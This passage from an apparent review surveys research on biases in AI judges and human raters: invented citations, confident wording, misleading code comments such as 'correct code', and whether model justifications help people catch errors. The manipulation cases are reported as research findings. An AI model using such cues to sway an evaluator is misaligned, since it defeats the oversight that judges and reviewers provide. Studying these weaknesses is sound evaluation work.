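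*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* found much smaller effects in strong general models. It measured how often a judge changed a correct verdict after the worse answer gained a feature and the better answer lost it. For citations and other appeals to authority, the rate was 3.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5.6% for o4-mini, but 28.9% for JudgeLM-7B, a small model trained specifically as a judge.

The test pairs may explain the low rates. After adding the citations, the researchers kept a pair only if another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still chose the answer that humans had originally preferred. This removed pairs in which the rewriting damaged the better answer, but it also removed pairs in which the citations led Gemini to choose the worse one, and those pairs would probably be the most likely to mislead other models. The TruthfulQA pairs are also harder than average because the wrong answer is a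 misconception that is already plausible.

In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) tested seven models on true and false claims, each with a real citation, a fabricated one or none. Models hallucinated more when a claim had a citation, whether real or fabricated. The cited publication's prestige made almost no difference, which suggests that the models reacted more to the presence of a citation than to its quality.

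### The cost of telling a judge to ignore citations

The obvious remedy is to tell the judge to disregard citations. When strictly instructed to do so, all three judges in the study by Zhao and colleagues rated practically every equivalent pair a tie. To test whether the instruction had drawbacks, the researchers built 100 more pairs in which both answers were correct but the cited one left out a necessary step. In one pair, the question is where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled. Both answers say Coahuila, Mexico, and mention a group called the Mascogos, but only the plain answer includes the evidence that connects the Mascogos to the Black Seminoles. Both annotators preferred the plain answer in 91 of the 100 pairs.

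The table shows how often each judge chose the more complete answer under five increasingly strict instructions.

| Instruction | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer overall | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Don't prefer an answer merely because it looks cited | 100% | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| Ignore citation format, length and polish by themselves | 99% | 91% | 82.5% |
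| Judge correctness first, then completeness of support | 99% | 71.5% | 79% |
| Call a tie if both final answers are correct | 2% | 11% | 15% |

With the ordinary prompt, the judges almost always chose the more complete answer, even though the other one had the citations. So a citation block could decide the choice between two equally good answers, but it couldn't make up for a missing step.

Under the stricter prompts, the judges called ties rather than going back to choosing the cited answer. This is expected in the last row, since judges under that prompt were supposed to disregard differences in support. The row above it is more worrying, because that prompt explicitly allows completeness to break a tie, yet Claude called a tie in 28.5% of comparisons and DeepSeek in 21%. The judges had lost the ability to tell complete support from incomplete support, but they could still recognise plain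 errors, and chose the correct answer at least 93% of the time when only one was correct.

The mildest warning did little harm. On the pairs with a slightly vaguer cited answer, it cut GPT-5.5's choices of that answer from 50.5% to zero, and the other two judges also stopped choosing it. This is a good reason to start with a mild warning and test anything stricter before relying on it.

Yin and colleagues also found that a warning raised accuracy against invented citations from 78.8% to 90.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 51.0% to 74.8% for Gemma. But the citations were always attached to the wrong answer, so a judge that rejected every cited answer would have scored 100%. The test of missing steps also attached citations only to the weaker answer. Neither test shows whether a warned judge would undervalue an answer whose sources really are better.

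Asking the judge to review its own verdict afterwards worked less well than warning it in advance. Of the 106 pairs that Claude Opus 4.6 got wrong, the warning corrected 62 and the self-critique 28. In its critiques, the model usually recognised that the citation was invented and the claim false, but still called its verdict unbiased because the chosen answer was relevant to the question.

Zhao and colleagues avoided most of the loss by splitting the task in two. In one call, the model reduces each answer to a fixed record of its conclusion, supporting facts, reasoning and gaps, with the source labels removed, and in another it compares the records. The three judges then chose the more complete answer at least 97% of the time, at five to six times the cost of a single verdict. But the record already lists missing support, so the model may do much of the judging before the comparison begins.

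### Citations in human and model votes

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* compares how people and models judge the same pairs of answers, without rewriting the answers. It covers 12,249 votes by 102 researchers on answers to scientific questions, and a set of 169 votes by annotators with PhDs. Four open models judged the same pairs: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 30B and Skywork-Critic 70B, which is trained specifically to judge.

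The study separates the number of citations from their variety. Variety is the entropy of the citations, where *pᵢ* is the share that go to source *i* out of *n* sources:

$$D = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

An answer that cites four sources once each has a variety of 2. If it cites each of them three times, the variety is still 2, but the number of citations rises from 4 to 12. An answer that cites one source 12 times has a variety of 0.

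The researchers who voted liked variety in citations but not a larger number of them. A one-standard-deviation advantage in variety was associated with a 1.8-point higher chance of winning, and the same advantage in number with a 3.5-point lower chance. Variety had a stronger effect on the models, between 5.2 and 7.5 points, but the models differed on number. Skywork-Critic penalised extra citations by 12.8 points, Llama penalised them slightly, and the other two showed no reliable effect. Neither people nor models reliably preferred newer or older sources.

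The smaller set of votes shows a more important difference. Some of its answers have numbered citations that don't match the reference list, such as a "[7]" with no seventh entry. People penalised these answers by about 10 points for each standard deviation of mismatch, and the models showed no comparable penalty. A judge could detect this fault without opening the sources. The human annotators could open them, however, so their stronger reaction may partly reflect other problems they found there.

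The researchers also altered the reference lists and ran the models again. Wrong years and scrambled titles made all four models less likely to choose the answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points, so the content of a reference has some effect on their choices. But a plausible wrong year reduced an answer's chance of being chosen more than an impossible future year did. Attaching the web addresses to the wrong titles, which would make the answer harder to check, reduced it by only 2 to 4 points. People didn't judge the altered lists.

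Members of the public seem less careful than these researchers. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 votes from people comparing AI systems that search the web. Answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, a model checked whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. In a Bradley–Terry analysis, where a positive coefficient means that answers with more citations of that kind tended to win, the coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. Miroyan and colleagues point out that this is only a correlation. An answer with many irrelevant citations may have won for some other reason.

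*SciArena* (2025), the source of the larger set of researchers' votes, reports a weaker effect of citation count than *Search Arena* does, and a clear preference for citations that support the claims they are attached to. Human readers therefore differ in how they respond to citations. Expertise or motivation could explain the difference, since a researcher who asks about a field may already know the papers.

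### Confident wording in peer review

Confident wording hardly misled the judges in Yin and colleagues' test, but those questions had definite answers. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested its effect on reviews of research papers, where judgement is more open. They took 504 papers, half of them accepted, from the submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each in a confident and a tentative style. Six models then reviewed the versions one at a time, giving an overall score from 1 to 10 and separate scores for soundness, significance, evidence and clarity.

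All six models gave the confident version the higher overall score more often than the tentative one. The difference was smallest for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored the confident version higher for 36% of papers and the tentative version higher for 27%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 40% and 6%. Claude's scores would have led to acceptance of only the confident version in 21.0% of cases and only the tentative version in 2.8%. All six models also scored the confident versions higher for soundness, significance and evidence, although the experiments and results were the same. Rewriting papers to resemble native or non-native English had no reliable effect on overall scores, so the models weren't reacting to just any change of style.

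Most of the effect comes from a penalty for hedging. The original papers contained 1.5 hedging expressions, such as "may" or "suggests", per thousand words. The confident versions had 0.8 and the tentative ones 13.6, so the confident versions were much closer to the originals. All six models scored the tentative versions below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions above the originals, and two scored them below. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues added hedges to the confident versions, all three models they retested gave lower scores. Removing emphatic words such as "clearly" reliably changed only Claude's scores.

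The lower scores for hedged writing may partly reflect weaker claims rather than bias. In one example, the original describes rewriting a paper "while preserving its underlying research content", and the tentative version has "while seeking to preserve" instead. That is a weaker claim, so a reviewer could fairly lower the score for evidence. In the automatic checks of content, the tentative versions scored as the least faithful of the rewrites, though still close to the originals.

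On the original papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores were closer to the human average than a typical human reviewer's were. Yet Claude also favoured confident wording by the largest ratio of the six models, so its agreement with people on those papers didn't reveal its sensitivity to tone. Human reviewers may have the same weakness, but this experiment can't show it because no people reviewed the rewritten papers.

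### Apparent complexity and authority in code

Code is useful for studying complexity because a researcher can make a program harder to read without changing what it does. For *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected 200 programming problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. They added six misleading features and asked model judges, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whether the code was correct. These models are old, so the effects may differ in size for current ones.

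To make programs look more complex, Moon and colleagues added functions that the programs never use. Adding one changed accuracy by about 3 points on average, in no consistent direction. Adding more had a clearer effect. With eight unused functions, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 89% of correct Python programs, up from 80%, but also 53% of incorrect ones, up from 37%. The extra functions made the programs five or six times as long, so the cause could be length rather than apparent complexity.

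Replacing sensible variable names with random strings of 24 letters is a better test of difficulty, since it adds no functions or steps. Gemini then accepted 48% of the incorrect Python programs instead of 37%. Most programmers would presumably find the renamed programs harder to read and check. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that machine and human readers respond in opposite ways to the same change, but Moon and colleagues didn't show the programs to people.

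A comment attributing the code to an expert had little effect, and almost none on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A comment attributing it to a beginner had a larger effect, lowering Claude's acceptance of correct Python programs from 64% to 53%. Outside code, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that attributing an answer to an expert, rather than leaving its origin unknown, shifted GPT-4o's choices by 18 points. The judges rarely mentioned authorship in their written reasons, so reading those reasons is a poor way to find out whether such a label mattered.

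The largest effects came from comments about the code itself. Adding the comment "correct code" at the top of a Python program raised the share of incorrect programs Claude accepted from 19% to 35%. Comments that misdescribed the task changed accuracy by 15 points on average, mostly by making judges reject correct code. A human reviewer might reasonably object to a false comment too, but the words "correct code" give a reviewer no reason to believe the program is correct.

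### Differences between readers and weaknesses they share

In an early study, *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Chen and colleagues tested people and models on fake references and rich formatting and found both susceptible. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) lists it among the studies that established these weaknesses. The models it tested are now obsolete, but there are still too few studies that test people and models on the same manipulation.

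The best evidence of a difference between people and models is that people penalized mismatched citations, while four open models judging the same answers did not. GPT-5.5's preference for vaguer answers with citations also differs from the annotators' verdicts, but that comparison is less secure because GPT-5.5 and the annotators received different instructions.

People and model judges both seem to be swayed by citations that don't support the answer. *Search Arena* found that people's votes favoured irrelevant citations nearly as much as relevant ones, and invented citations led newer model judges to choose false answers. These results come from different questions, so they don't show that people and model judges would fail on the same answer, or equally often. But they make it unsafe to assume that a person will reject a badly sourced answer that a model judge has accepted.

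The experiments on confident wording and apparent complexity show only how models respond, because none of them tested the rewritten papers or programs on people. Models and people probably respond differently to random variable names, while a confident tone may well appeal to both.

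## Comparing human and model votes on answers as they were written

Votes on answers that haven't been rewritten show how often people and model judges disagree in practice, but length, layout and quality vary together in these answers. Comparing people's and judges' votes on the same pairs removes part of this problem. If longer answers tend to be better, both have the same reason to choose them, so quality alone shouldn't make one choose them more often than the other.

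This reasoning fails when one reader is better at recognising quality. If sound analyses tend to be long, a reader who can recognise them will choose long reports more often than a reader who can't, even without caring about length.

### Adjusting for everything else that differs

DSArena, the site where people compare data-analysis reports, shows how researchers handle this statistically. A user submits a question and a dataset. Two AI agents, models that can run code and create files on their own, each analyse the data and write a report, and the user votes without knowing which models they are. Sun and colleagues collected 2,038 votes from 779 users on 12 models. They then extended the Bradley–Terry model so that the odds of report A beating report B also depend on nine measured features:

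$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = \delta + (\eta_A - \eta_B) + \sum_{j=1}^{9} \alpha_j z_j$$

Here *η* is the general strength of the model behind each report. Including it keeps a feature from seeming to win votes only because strong models produce a lot of it. *δ* accounts for any advantage of being shown in position A. Each *zⱼ* is the difference between the two reports in one feature, such as the number of words or figures, and *αⱼ* measures how much that difference affects the vote when the other eight stay fixed.

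The adjustment changes the result for length. The report with more words won 68.3% of the time. When the analysis controlled only for the strength of the models, a one-standard-deviation advantage in words was associated with 28% higher odds of winning. When it included all nine features, the same advantage was associated with 19% lower odds, but the confidence interval ran from 48% lower to 26% higher, so length had no clear effect. Figures, tables and running time were still associated with 58% to 68% higher odds. People were apparently voting for charts, tables and longer work by the agent, and reports with those also tend to have more words.

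None of the nine features measures correctness. If reports with more charts also contain sounder analysis, the regression will attribute the effect of that analysis on votes to the charts. A chart is also more than presentation, since a plot of a model's errors can contain evidence that the text lacks.

### Charts and signs of work

Three model judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro, voted on 500 of the same pairs. The table shows how often each kind of reader chose the report with more of a feature, or the one that took less time. A tool call is a single action by the agent, such as running a script.

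| Feature of the chosen report | People | Mean of the three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| More figures | 69.7% | 56.7% | +13.0 |
| More pages | 68.9% | 57.6% | +11.3 |
| Shorter running time | 37.4% | 31.1% | +6.3 |
| More generated files | 64.9% | 71.7% | −6.8 |
| More tool calls | 60.6% | 67.9% | −7.3 |

In every row, the human and model rates are on the same side of 50%, so both groups leaned the same way and differed only in how strongly. The gap for words was only 2.9 points, so the gap for pages probably has more to do with figures, which fill pages without adding words, than with a preference for more text.

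This reverses the usual account, in which appearance misleads models but not people. The judges had superficial cues of their own, though. They were more likely than people to choose reports from agents that made more tool calls and left more files behind, neither of which necessarily improves the analysis. Sun and colleagues also don't describe how the judges viewed the charts, and a model that reads charts poorly would give them less weight for that reason alone.

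Across all 2,038 votes, people chose the report with more pages 50.4% of the time, compared with 68.9% in the 500 pairs that the judges saw. They chose the report with more figures 57.2% of the time across all votes and 69.7% in those 500 pairs. Differences this large would be very unlikely if the 500 pairs were a random sample, and the paper doesn't explain them. The gaps between people and judges may be smaller or absent in the full collection.

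Each judge agreed with the human vote on 66% to 67% of the pairs. Only one person voted on each pair, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed. The disagreements still affected the rankings of the 12 models. The judges' rankings had correlations of 0.46 to 0.64 with the human ranking, where 1 would mean the same order.

### Who decided which report was correct

In 37 of the 500 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had the better figures and the other was more correct. People chose the more correct report in 15 of these pairs (40.5%). Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose it in 25 (67.6%), and the other two judges each chose it in 29 (78.4%).

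The judges themselves decided which report was more correct, and Sun and colleagues report no check of those decisions by a statistician or anyone else. A judge will tend to choose the report it considers more correct, so the judges' high rates partly reflect their consistency. The human rate combines voters who missed an error, voters who noticed it but cared more about something else, and voters who were right when the judges were wrong. The rates therefore don't establish that people prefer a pretty report to a correct one.

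The sample is also small. The 95% confidence interval for the human rate runs from about 26% to 57%, so the voters may have had no overall preference between the better figures and the supposedly more correct analysis. The evidence that people and judges chose differently is stronger than the evidence that people preferred the better figures.

One disagreement does favour the judges. It concerned survival analysis, which estimates how long something takes to happen when some subjects' outcomes are still unknown at the end of the study. The user preferred the report with stronger charts. Two of the judges explained that the other report dealt properly with the unknown outcomes and didn't treat the failure to find a difference as proof that there was none. Both are basic requirements in statistics that a user without training could easily miss.

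Users have some advantages too, since they chose the question and supplied the data. When they gave reasons for their votes, 48.5% ticked "More accurate" and 31.8% "Better charts". This shows that many of them believed they were rewarding accuracy, but they may not have checked it.

*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), an older study, points in the same direction. It used real conversations between users and models to break down the preferences of people and 32 models into separate properties. People were less sensitive to errors, favoured answers that supported their own position and disliked it when a model admitted its limits. Advanced models such as GPT-4-Turbo put more weight on correctness, clarity and harmlessness. Those models are now obsolete, but the result already gave reason in 2024 to doubt that people are the more careful readers.

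### Seeing the same differences and choosing differently

Two readers can disagree because they see different things in an answer or because they want different things from it. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes. They had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of answers, judging which answer was better overall and, separately, which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as humour, specificity or rigour. Seven people then did a smaller version of the task, with 23 pairs and two or three attributes per pair.

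The majority of people and the majority of models agreed on 54 of the 55 attribute comparisons, and people were tied on the other. The two majorities agreed on which answer was better overall in only 13 of the 22 cases that had a human majority.

One user asks how to care for themselves after having a tooth removed. The first answer recommends flossing and keeping the mouth from getting too dry, and the second tells the user to see a doctor or nurse. People and models both found the first answer more specific and the second more cautious, but people preferred the specific answer by 4 votes to 2, while models preferred the cautious one by 13 to 8. Another user asks whether 1 + 1 is 11. The first answer plays along with the joke while conceding that the sum is 2, and the second explains the arithmetic. Both groups found the first answer funnier and the second more rigorous, but people preferred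 the joke by 4 to 1, while models preferred the explanation by 11 to 10.

These cases can't show how often people and models disagree in general, because Cao and colleagues picked 21 of the 23 for disagreement among the models. A majority of 11 to 10 would flip if one model changed its vote. People also disagreed with each other. Any two of them chose the same overall winner 62.1% of the time, though they agreed on 92.3% of the attribute comparisons. When they compared two pieces of advice on buying a stand mixer, all seven agreed about which was more concise and which was more vivid, but they split 3 to 3, with one abstention, on which was better.

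*JudgeProfile* gives little support for explaining the 37 data-analysis reports in the same way, with people and judges seeing the same errors but caring about them to different degrees, because correctness is one of the attributes on which readers agree least. When two models chose different winners, they still agreed 96% of the time about which answer was wordier, but only 64% about which was more factually accurate. Even these figures are inflated, since they include only attribute judgements that stayed the same when the two answers swapped places. Without that filter, models agreed on attributes no more often than they agreed on the winner, about 77% of the time in both cases.

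The distinction is still useful in practice. Cao and colleagues kept each model's attribute judgements and used existing preference labels to recalculate how much each attribute should count. Average agreement with labels not used in the calculation rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 models improved. Some of the disagreement between a judge and the readers it stands in for therefore comes from how the judge weights attributes, which is easier to change than how well it assesses them.

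### What human and model reviewers comment on

In peer review, both human and model readers explain their judgments. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares reviews of about 9,000 submissions to the 2026 ICLR conference, each of which had one review written entirely by a person and one written entirely by a model. Because both reviews concern the same paper, differences between papers can't explain differences between the two sets of reviews. GPT-4o labelled the strengths and weaknesses that each review mentioned.

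About 17% of the human reviews listed clarity as a strength, and the model reviews did so about a third less often. Human reviewers were also 58% more likely to list clarity as a weakness and 32% more likely to comment on a paper's relevance. Model reviews were more than twice as likely to bring up reproducibility and 84% more likely to bring up scalability. They were slightly more generous too, with an average score of 4.43 against 4.13. (The paper's abstract describes this difference as a full point, but its own figures put it at 0.3.)

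These votes resemble the data-analysis votes fairly closely. People gave more weight to how easily they could take in the work, and models to whether somebody could repeat or extend it. One possible reason is that a person who has struggled through a badly written paper has reason to complain, while a model can read it without difficulty. A model reviewer would then let obscure writing pass, which would matter more if authors began revising their papers to raise a predicted score.

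But how often reviewers mention a subject doesn't show how much it affected their decision. A commercial detector labeled the reviews as human or model-written, and it can make mistakes. The conference also banned model-written reviews, and reviewers who broke this rule may have asked their models to focus on particular things. A model that shows little interest in clarity can still be swayed by style, since the model reviewers tested by Macharla Vasu and colleagues gave lower scores to tentatively worded papers.

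### Scientific prose that a model has edited

In a pilot study, Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, found that readers preferred a model's polished version to plain human prose, which may be surprising if people care so much about clarity. They asked 20 researchers in language processing to compare passages from published papers with versions that GPT-3.5 had been told to improve. Two readers judged each of the 200 pairs without being told which version was which.

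The readers preferred the edited version most strongly for clarity (an effect size of 0.38 standard deviations), then for excitement (0.26). The effects were smaller for authenticity (0.12) and trustworthiness (0.10), and the effect for trustworthiness was not statistically significant. Yet the edited passages in the larger set of 3,000 pairs from which these came had longer words, a less varied vocabulary and more elaborate sentences. Experts reading about their own field evidently mind such language less than the members of the public who rejected jargon in the rewriting experiments.

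The study's design somewhat favoured the edited passages. Several of the editing prompts asked for better coherence or readability. The researchers also picked the 200 pairs by hand from the 300 in which the two versions differed most, leaving out those with obvious traces of a model, so readers were less likely to see the clumsiest edits. In interviews afterwards, five of the readers spoke mostly negatively about model writing, although the ratings as a whole favoured it.

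Knowing who wrote a text can affect readers' preferences more than the text itself does. In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), 69 readers with a background in machine learning chose between three abstracts of the same paper: the original, a version edited by Llama 3.1 8B, and one Llama wrote from the full paper. They chose the edited version 45% of the time and the other two 27% to 28% each. But the preference came from the readers who knew how each abstract had been produced, and they chose the edited one 55% of the time. Readers who didn't know showed no significant preference and couldn't identify the authorship better than chance. Those who knew may have been drawn to the idea of a human text polished by a machine.

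The readers in this experiment had studied one of the three abstracts closely before they saw the other two. They chose that abstract only 22% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Akpinar and colleagues suggest that close scrutiny puts a text at a disadvantage. If so, an ordinary vote, which people often cast after a quick look, may favour answers that would do worse under careful reading.

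Neither study asked model judges to vote, so neither can show a difference between human and model readers. Their results do make it hard to argue that people generally dislike model-written prose. An earlier experiment in *AI-AI Bias* (2024) suggests that the kind of text matters. Research assistants chose GPT-4's version of a scientific abstract over the human version 60% of the time, but its version of a product description only 28% of the time.

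### Everyday questions and advice

The familiar view that models favor long and formal answers more than people do is best supported for informal advice. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) looked for recurring differences between paired answers instead of starting with a list of suspected biases. They then estimated how each difference changes an answer's chance of winning when length and the other differences are held fixed. Their main collection has 27,734 pairs and excludes questions with one right answer, which removes the most obvious effect of correctness.

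On this collection, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed with people about 70% of the time. All three leaned towards answers about concrete structures and measurable processes, while people leaned towards answers that accept flexibility and uncertainty. GPT-5.1 and Claude also favoured refusals of harmful or inappropriate requests more than people did. This fits the votes on tooth extraction and Li and colleagues' finding that people dislike it when models admit their limits. But the disagreement is about what an answer should do and has little to do with presentation.

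The result on length and formality comes from a separate set of Reddit threads. In a forum for academic advice, people tended to prefer concise, informal comments, while GPT-5.1 preferred longer and more formal ones. However, GPT-5.1 agreed with the Reddit users on only about 30% of the pairs in this forum and a legal one, which is below the 50% expected by chance. Accidentally swapping the winning and losing comments in the data would turn 70% agreement into 30%. If that happened, people preferred longer and more formal advice, just as GPT-5.1 did. The low figure may be genuine, since Reddit users reward different things than a chatbot's customers do, but the result needs checking before it can support a claim about human taste.

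### Which reader is drawn to appearance

Only the votes on Reddit advice fit the usual account that models respond to appearance and people to substance, and those data may be faulty. In data analysis, people gave more weight to charts, while the model judges gave more weight to signs of work. Experts reading scientific prose liked a model's polished writing when asked about clarity.

Whether a feature such as length counts for or against an answer can depend on the material. Cao and colleagues found that always choosing the wordier answer would match 79% of the labels in Nectar, a dataset labelled by AI, but only 27% in PPE Best-of-K, where the labels come from benchmarks. People can also reject a longer answer in a controlled rewrite but choose the data report with more pages, because an extra chart may save them time that padding would waste.

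Much of this may be because some answers are harder to check than others. Someone who asks for advice can read two short answers in full and judge them directly, so formality adds little. But someone comparing two 13-page statistical reports usually can't redo the analysis, and has to rely on whether the charts are clear and the work looks complete. If so, appearance sways people most in long technical work, where mistakes are also hardest for them to find. No study has tested this explanation by giving the same people both kinds of task and having independent experts decide which answers are correct.

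## Experiments on how well people find errors in different presentations

Researchers measure how well people check answers, rather than which answers they prefer, by showing them answers with known errors and counting the errors they catch.

### One solution shown as text, code or a graph

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues used solutions to problems from GSM8K, a collection of multi-step school maths questions. Each solution had four to seven steps, and most contained a planted error, such as a miscalculation, a wrong unit conversion or a missing step. A language model turned each solution into four displays by filling in fixed templates.

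One display was ordinary step-by-step text. The interactive text version highlighted key numbers and showed one step at a time. The interactive code version presented the steps as lines of simple code that the reader could run one by one. The interactive graph drew each quantity as a box and linked the boxes by the operations between them. All three interactive displays gave every quantity its own colour and kept the problem and a summary of its numbers beside the solution.

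The 125 participants were undergraduates at two American universities. Each used only one display to mark ten solutions correct or incorrect and name the faulty step.

| Display | Correct verdicts | Faulty step located | Mean time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
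| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Readers were better at reaching verdicts and locating the error with all three interactive displays than with ordinary text. The differences in verdicts among the three displays could be due to chance. The differences in time could be too, since the graph saved about seven seconds and the standard deviation was around 40 seconds. Readers of the graph caught more errors and apparently took no longer.

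The verdict scores are hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. Marking every solution incorrect would have scored 90%, higher than any of the four groups. Depending on how people judged the one correct solution, the averages imply that readers of ordinary text caught between 71% and 82% of the flawed solutions, and readers of the graph caught between 84% and 95%. These ranges don't overlap, so the graph group caught more. But with only about 31 judgments of correct solutions per display, the study can hardly show whether the graph also led people to reject good work. The location figures are more reliable, because someone who rejects everything still has to identify the step containing the error.

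The paper also reports the same overall test result for verdicts, location and time, which is very unlikely for three different outcomes. The separate comparisons between displays do differ from one another, and the evidence for the graph comes from those comparisons.

Each interactive display changed several things at once, so we can't tell whether the colours, the summary or the slower pace caused the effect. The participants were also university students checking sums meant for children. They could have solved every problem themselves, whereas people reviewing a model's output often can't.

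### Rearranging the text

Lim and colleagues found that people located errors best in ordinary text, not in the more popular plan format. This counts against the broader idea that more visible structure always helps. It doesn't confirm the advantage of interactive displays, because none of the six formats was interactive. Ordinary text came last in the other experiment, which compared it with different formats.

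GPT-5 wrote the solutions to questions in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge. Lim and colleagues kept only the 27 problems, out of 140, on which all six formats led to the right answer. They planted a wrong calculation or a false premise in some of the solutions to nine of these problems, so the samples are small.

| Format | Flawed solutions doubted | Faulty step located, among people who named a step | Correct solutions doubted |
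|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 |
| Ordinary step-by-step text | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 |
| Several solutions and a majority vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 |
| Series of smaller problems | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 |
| General template, then solution | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 |

People doubted the flawed solutions at nearly the same rate in every format, between 92% and 96%, but the formats differed in how often people could locate the error. The difference in locating errors between ordinary text and the plan is hard to attribute to chance. The difference in false alarms is only three responses, so it is weak evidence.

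Even people who found the right step often misunderstood the error. They named its type correctly in 43 of 109 cases, and in none of the 12 cases where they had found an error in the plan format. Some may have found the categories confusing, since a wrong number can look like either a bad calculation or a bad assumption.

Lim and colleagues also asked whether people would verify the reasoning before using it, on a scale from 1 ("definitely") to 5 (would not). The direct answer averaged 1.84, ordinary text 2.44 and the plan 2.64. The plan, which was the most popular format, was also the one people said they were least likely to verify, though the difference from ordinary text is small.

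In both experiments, presentation affected how well people located errors more than how well they noticed them. The graph's advantage over text was 19 points for location and 12 for verdicts. A reviewer who senses a problem but can't find it has little to tell the writer, and may approve the answer.

### A measure that gives no credit for accepting everything

Both experiments compare ways of showing the reasoning. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues measured whether seeing the reasoning helps at all, compared with seeing only the final answer. To measure verifiability, they first have a reader judge the final answer alone, and this judgment puts each case into one of four cells.

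| | Wrong verdict from the answer alone | Right verdict from the answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | Missed error | Caught error |
| The answer is right | Doubted answer | Accepted answer |

The reader then judges with the justification in view. For each cell, *v* is the share of these new verdicts that are correct, and verifiability is the plain average of the four:

$$V = \frac{1}{4}\left(v_{\text{missed}} + v_{\text{caught}} + v_{\text{doubted}} + v_{\text{accepted}}\right)$$

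Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 90 of them right. A reader who sees only the answers accepts 80 of the right ones and rejects 5 of the 10 wrong ones, so the reader's accuracy is 85%. If justifications then persuade the reader to accept every answer, accuracy rises to 90%, even though the reader now misses every error. Verifiability reflects this failure. The two cells with wrong answers score 0 and the two with right answers score 1, so the average is 0.5.

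Rejecting everything also scores 0.5. A justification that changes none of the reader's verdicts gets the same score, because the reader stays wrong in two cells and right in the other two. To score higher, justifications have to correct wrong verdicts without overturning too many correct ones.

The equal weighting has a cost. When a model rarely errs, a few wrong answers decide half its score.

### The test with students

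Zhu and colleagues gave 40 competition maths problems to 19 undergraduates who had passed a screening test. Each student judged eight answers with a justification and eight without, spending at most four minutes on each answer and using no calculator or scratch paper. They were right 83.6% of the time without a justification and 80.9% with one.

That difference is about four verdicts out of roughly 150 in each condition, so the justifications had no measurable effect. Half the answers were wrong, so a student who accepted everything would have scored 50%. These students did check the answers, and could do most of the checking from the problem itself.

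The study also had to show that model judges could substitute for people. The judges were GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When the justification was visible, their agreement with the students averaged a kappa of 0.50, which Zhu and colleagues call high. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

The agreement between the students and the model judges is only weak evidence that the same bad justifications fool both. The students were right 80.9% of the time and the judges 84.8%. Two readers with those accuracies and unrelated mistakes would still agree on about 71.5% of the answers, which gives a kappa of about 0.43 when half the answers are wrong. Most of the agreement therefore comes from both being right most of the time. Every later result in the paper comes from the model judges alone.

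### Verifiability after training and in stronger models

Zhu and colleagues followed two small open models, Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, through their training. Both were trained first to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and finally to favour answers that had won in a set of comparisons, a stage called preference optimisation. Accuracy rose a great deal, but Zhu and colleagues conclude that verifiability hardly changed.

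In the detailed figures, verifiability rose by 0.05 to 0.13 between the first stage and the released model in all eight combinations of model and benchmark. Nearly all of the gain came from right answers becoming easier to confirm. On average, wrong answers became no easier to catch.

After preference optimisation, the judges' average error detection rate across the two cells with wrong answers fell in all eight combinations, by 2 to 8 points. With Tulu on GSM8K, for example, before preference optimisation justifications exposed 71.7% of the errors that the judges missed from the answer alone, compared with 60.2% afterwards.

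Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training makes every answer fluent and so removes cues that would reveal a bad one. Alternatively, a more accurate model may make fewer easy mistakes, leaving the judges with the hard ones. That can't explain much of the result for OLMo on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, because OLMo's accuracy rose only from 25.9% to 27.3%, while the judges' success at finding its errors fell by almost five points.

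The comparison of seven finished models is harder to interpret. On GSM8K, three small models answered 75% to 88% of questions correctly and had verifiability scores of 0.76 to 0.80. The other four models were more accurate, at 93% to 98%, but had verifiability scores of only 0.57 to 0.65. When judges had missed an error after seeing only the answer, the small models' justifications led them to the correct verdict 47% to 60% of the time, compared with 7% to 22% for the more accurate models' justifications.

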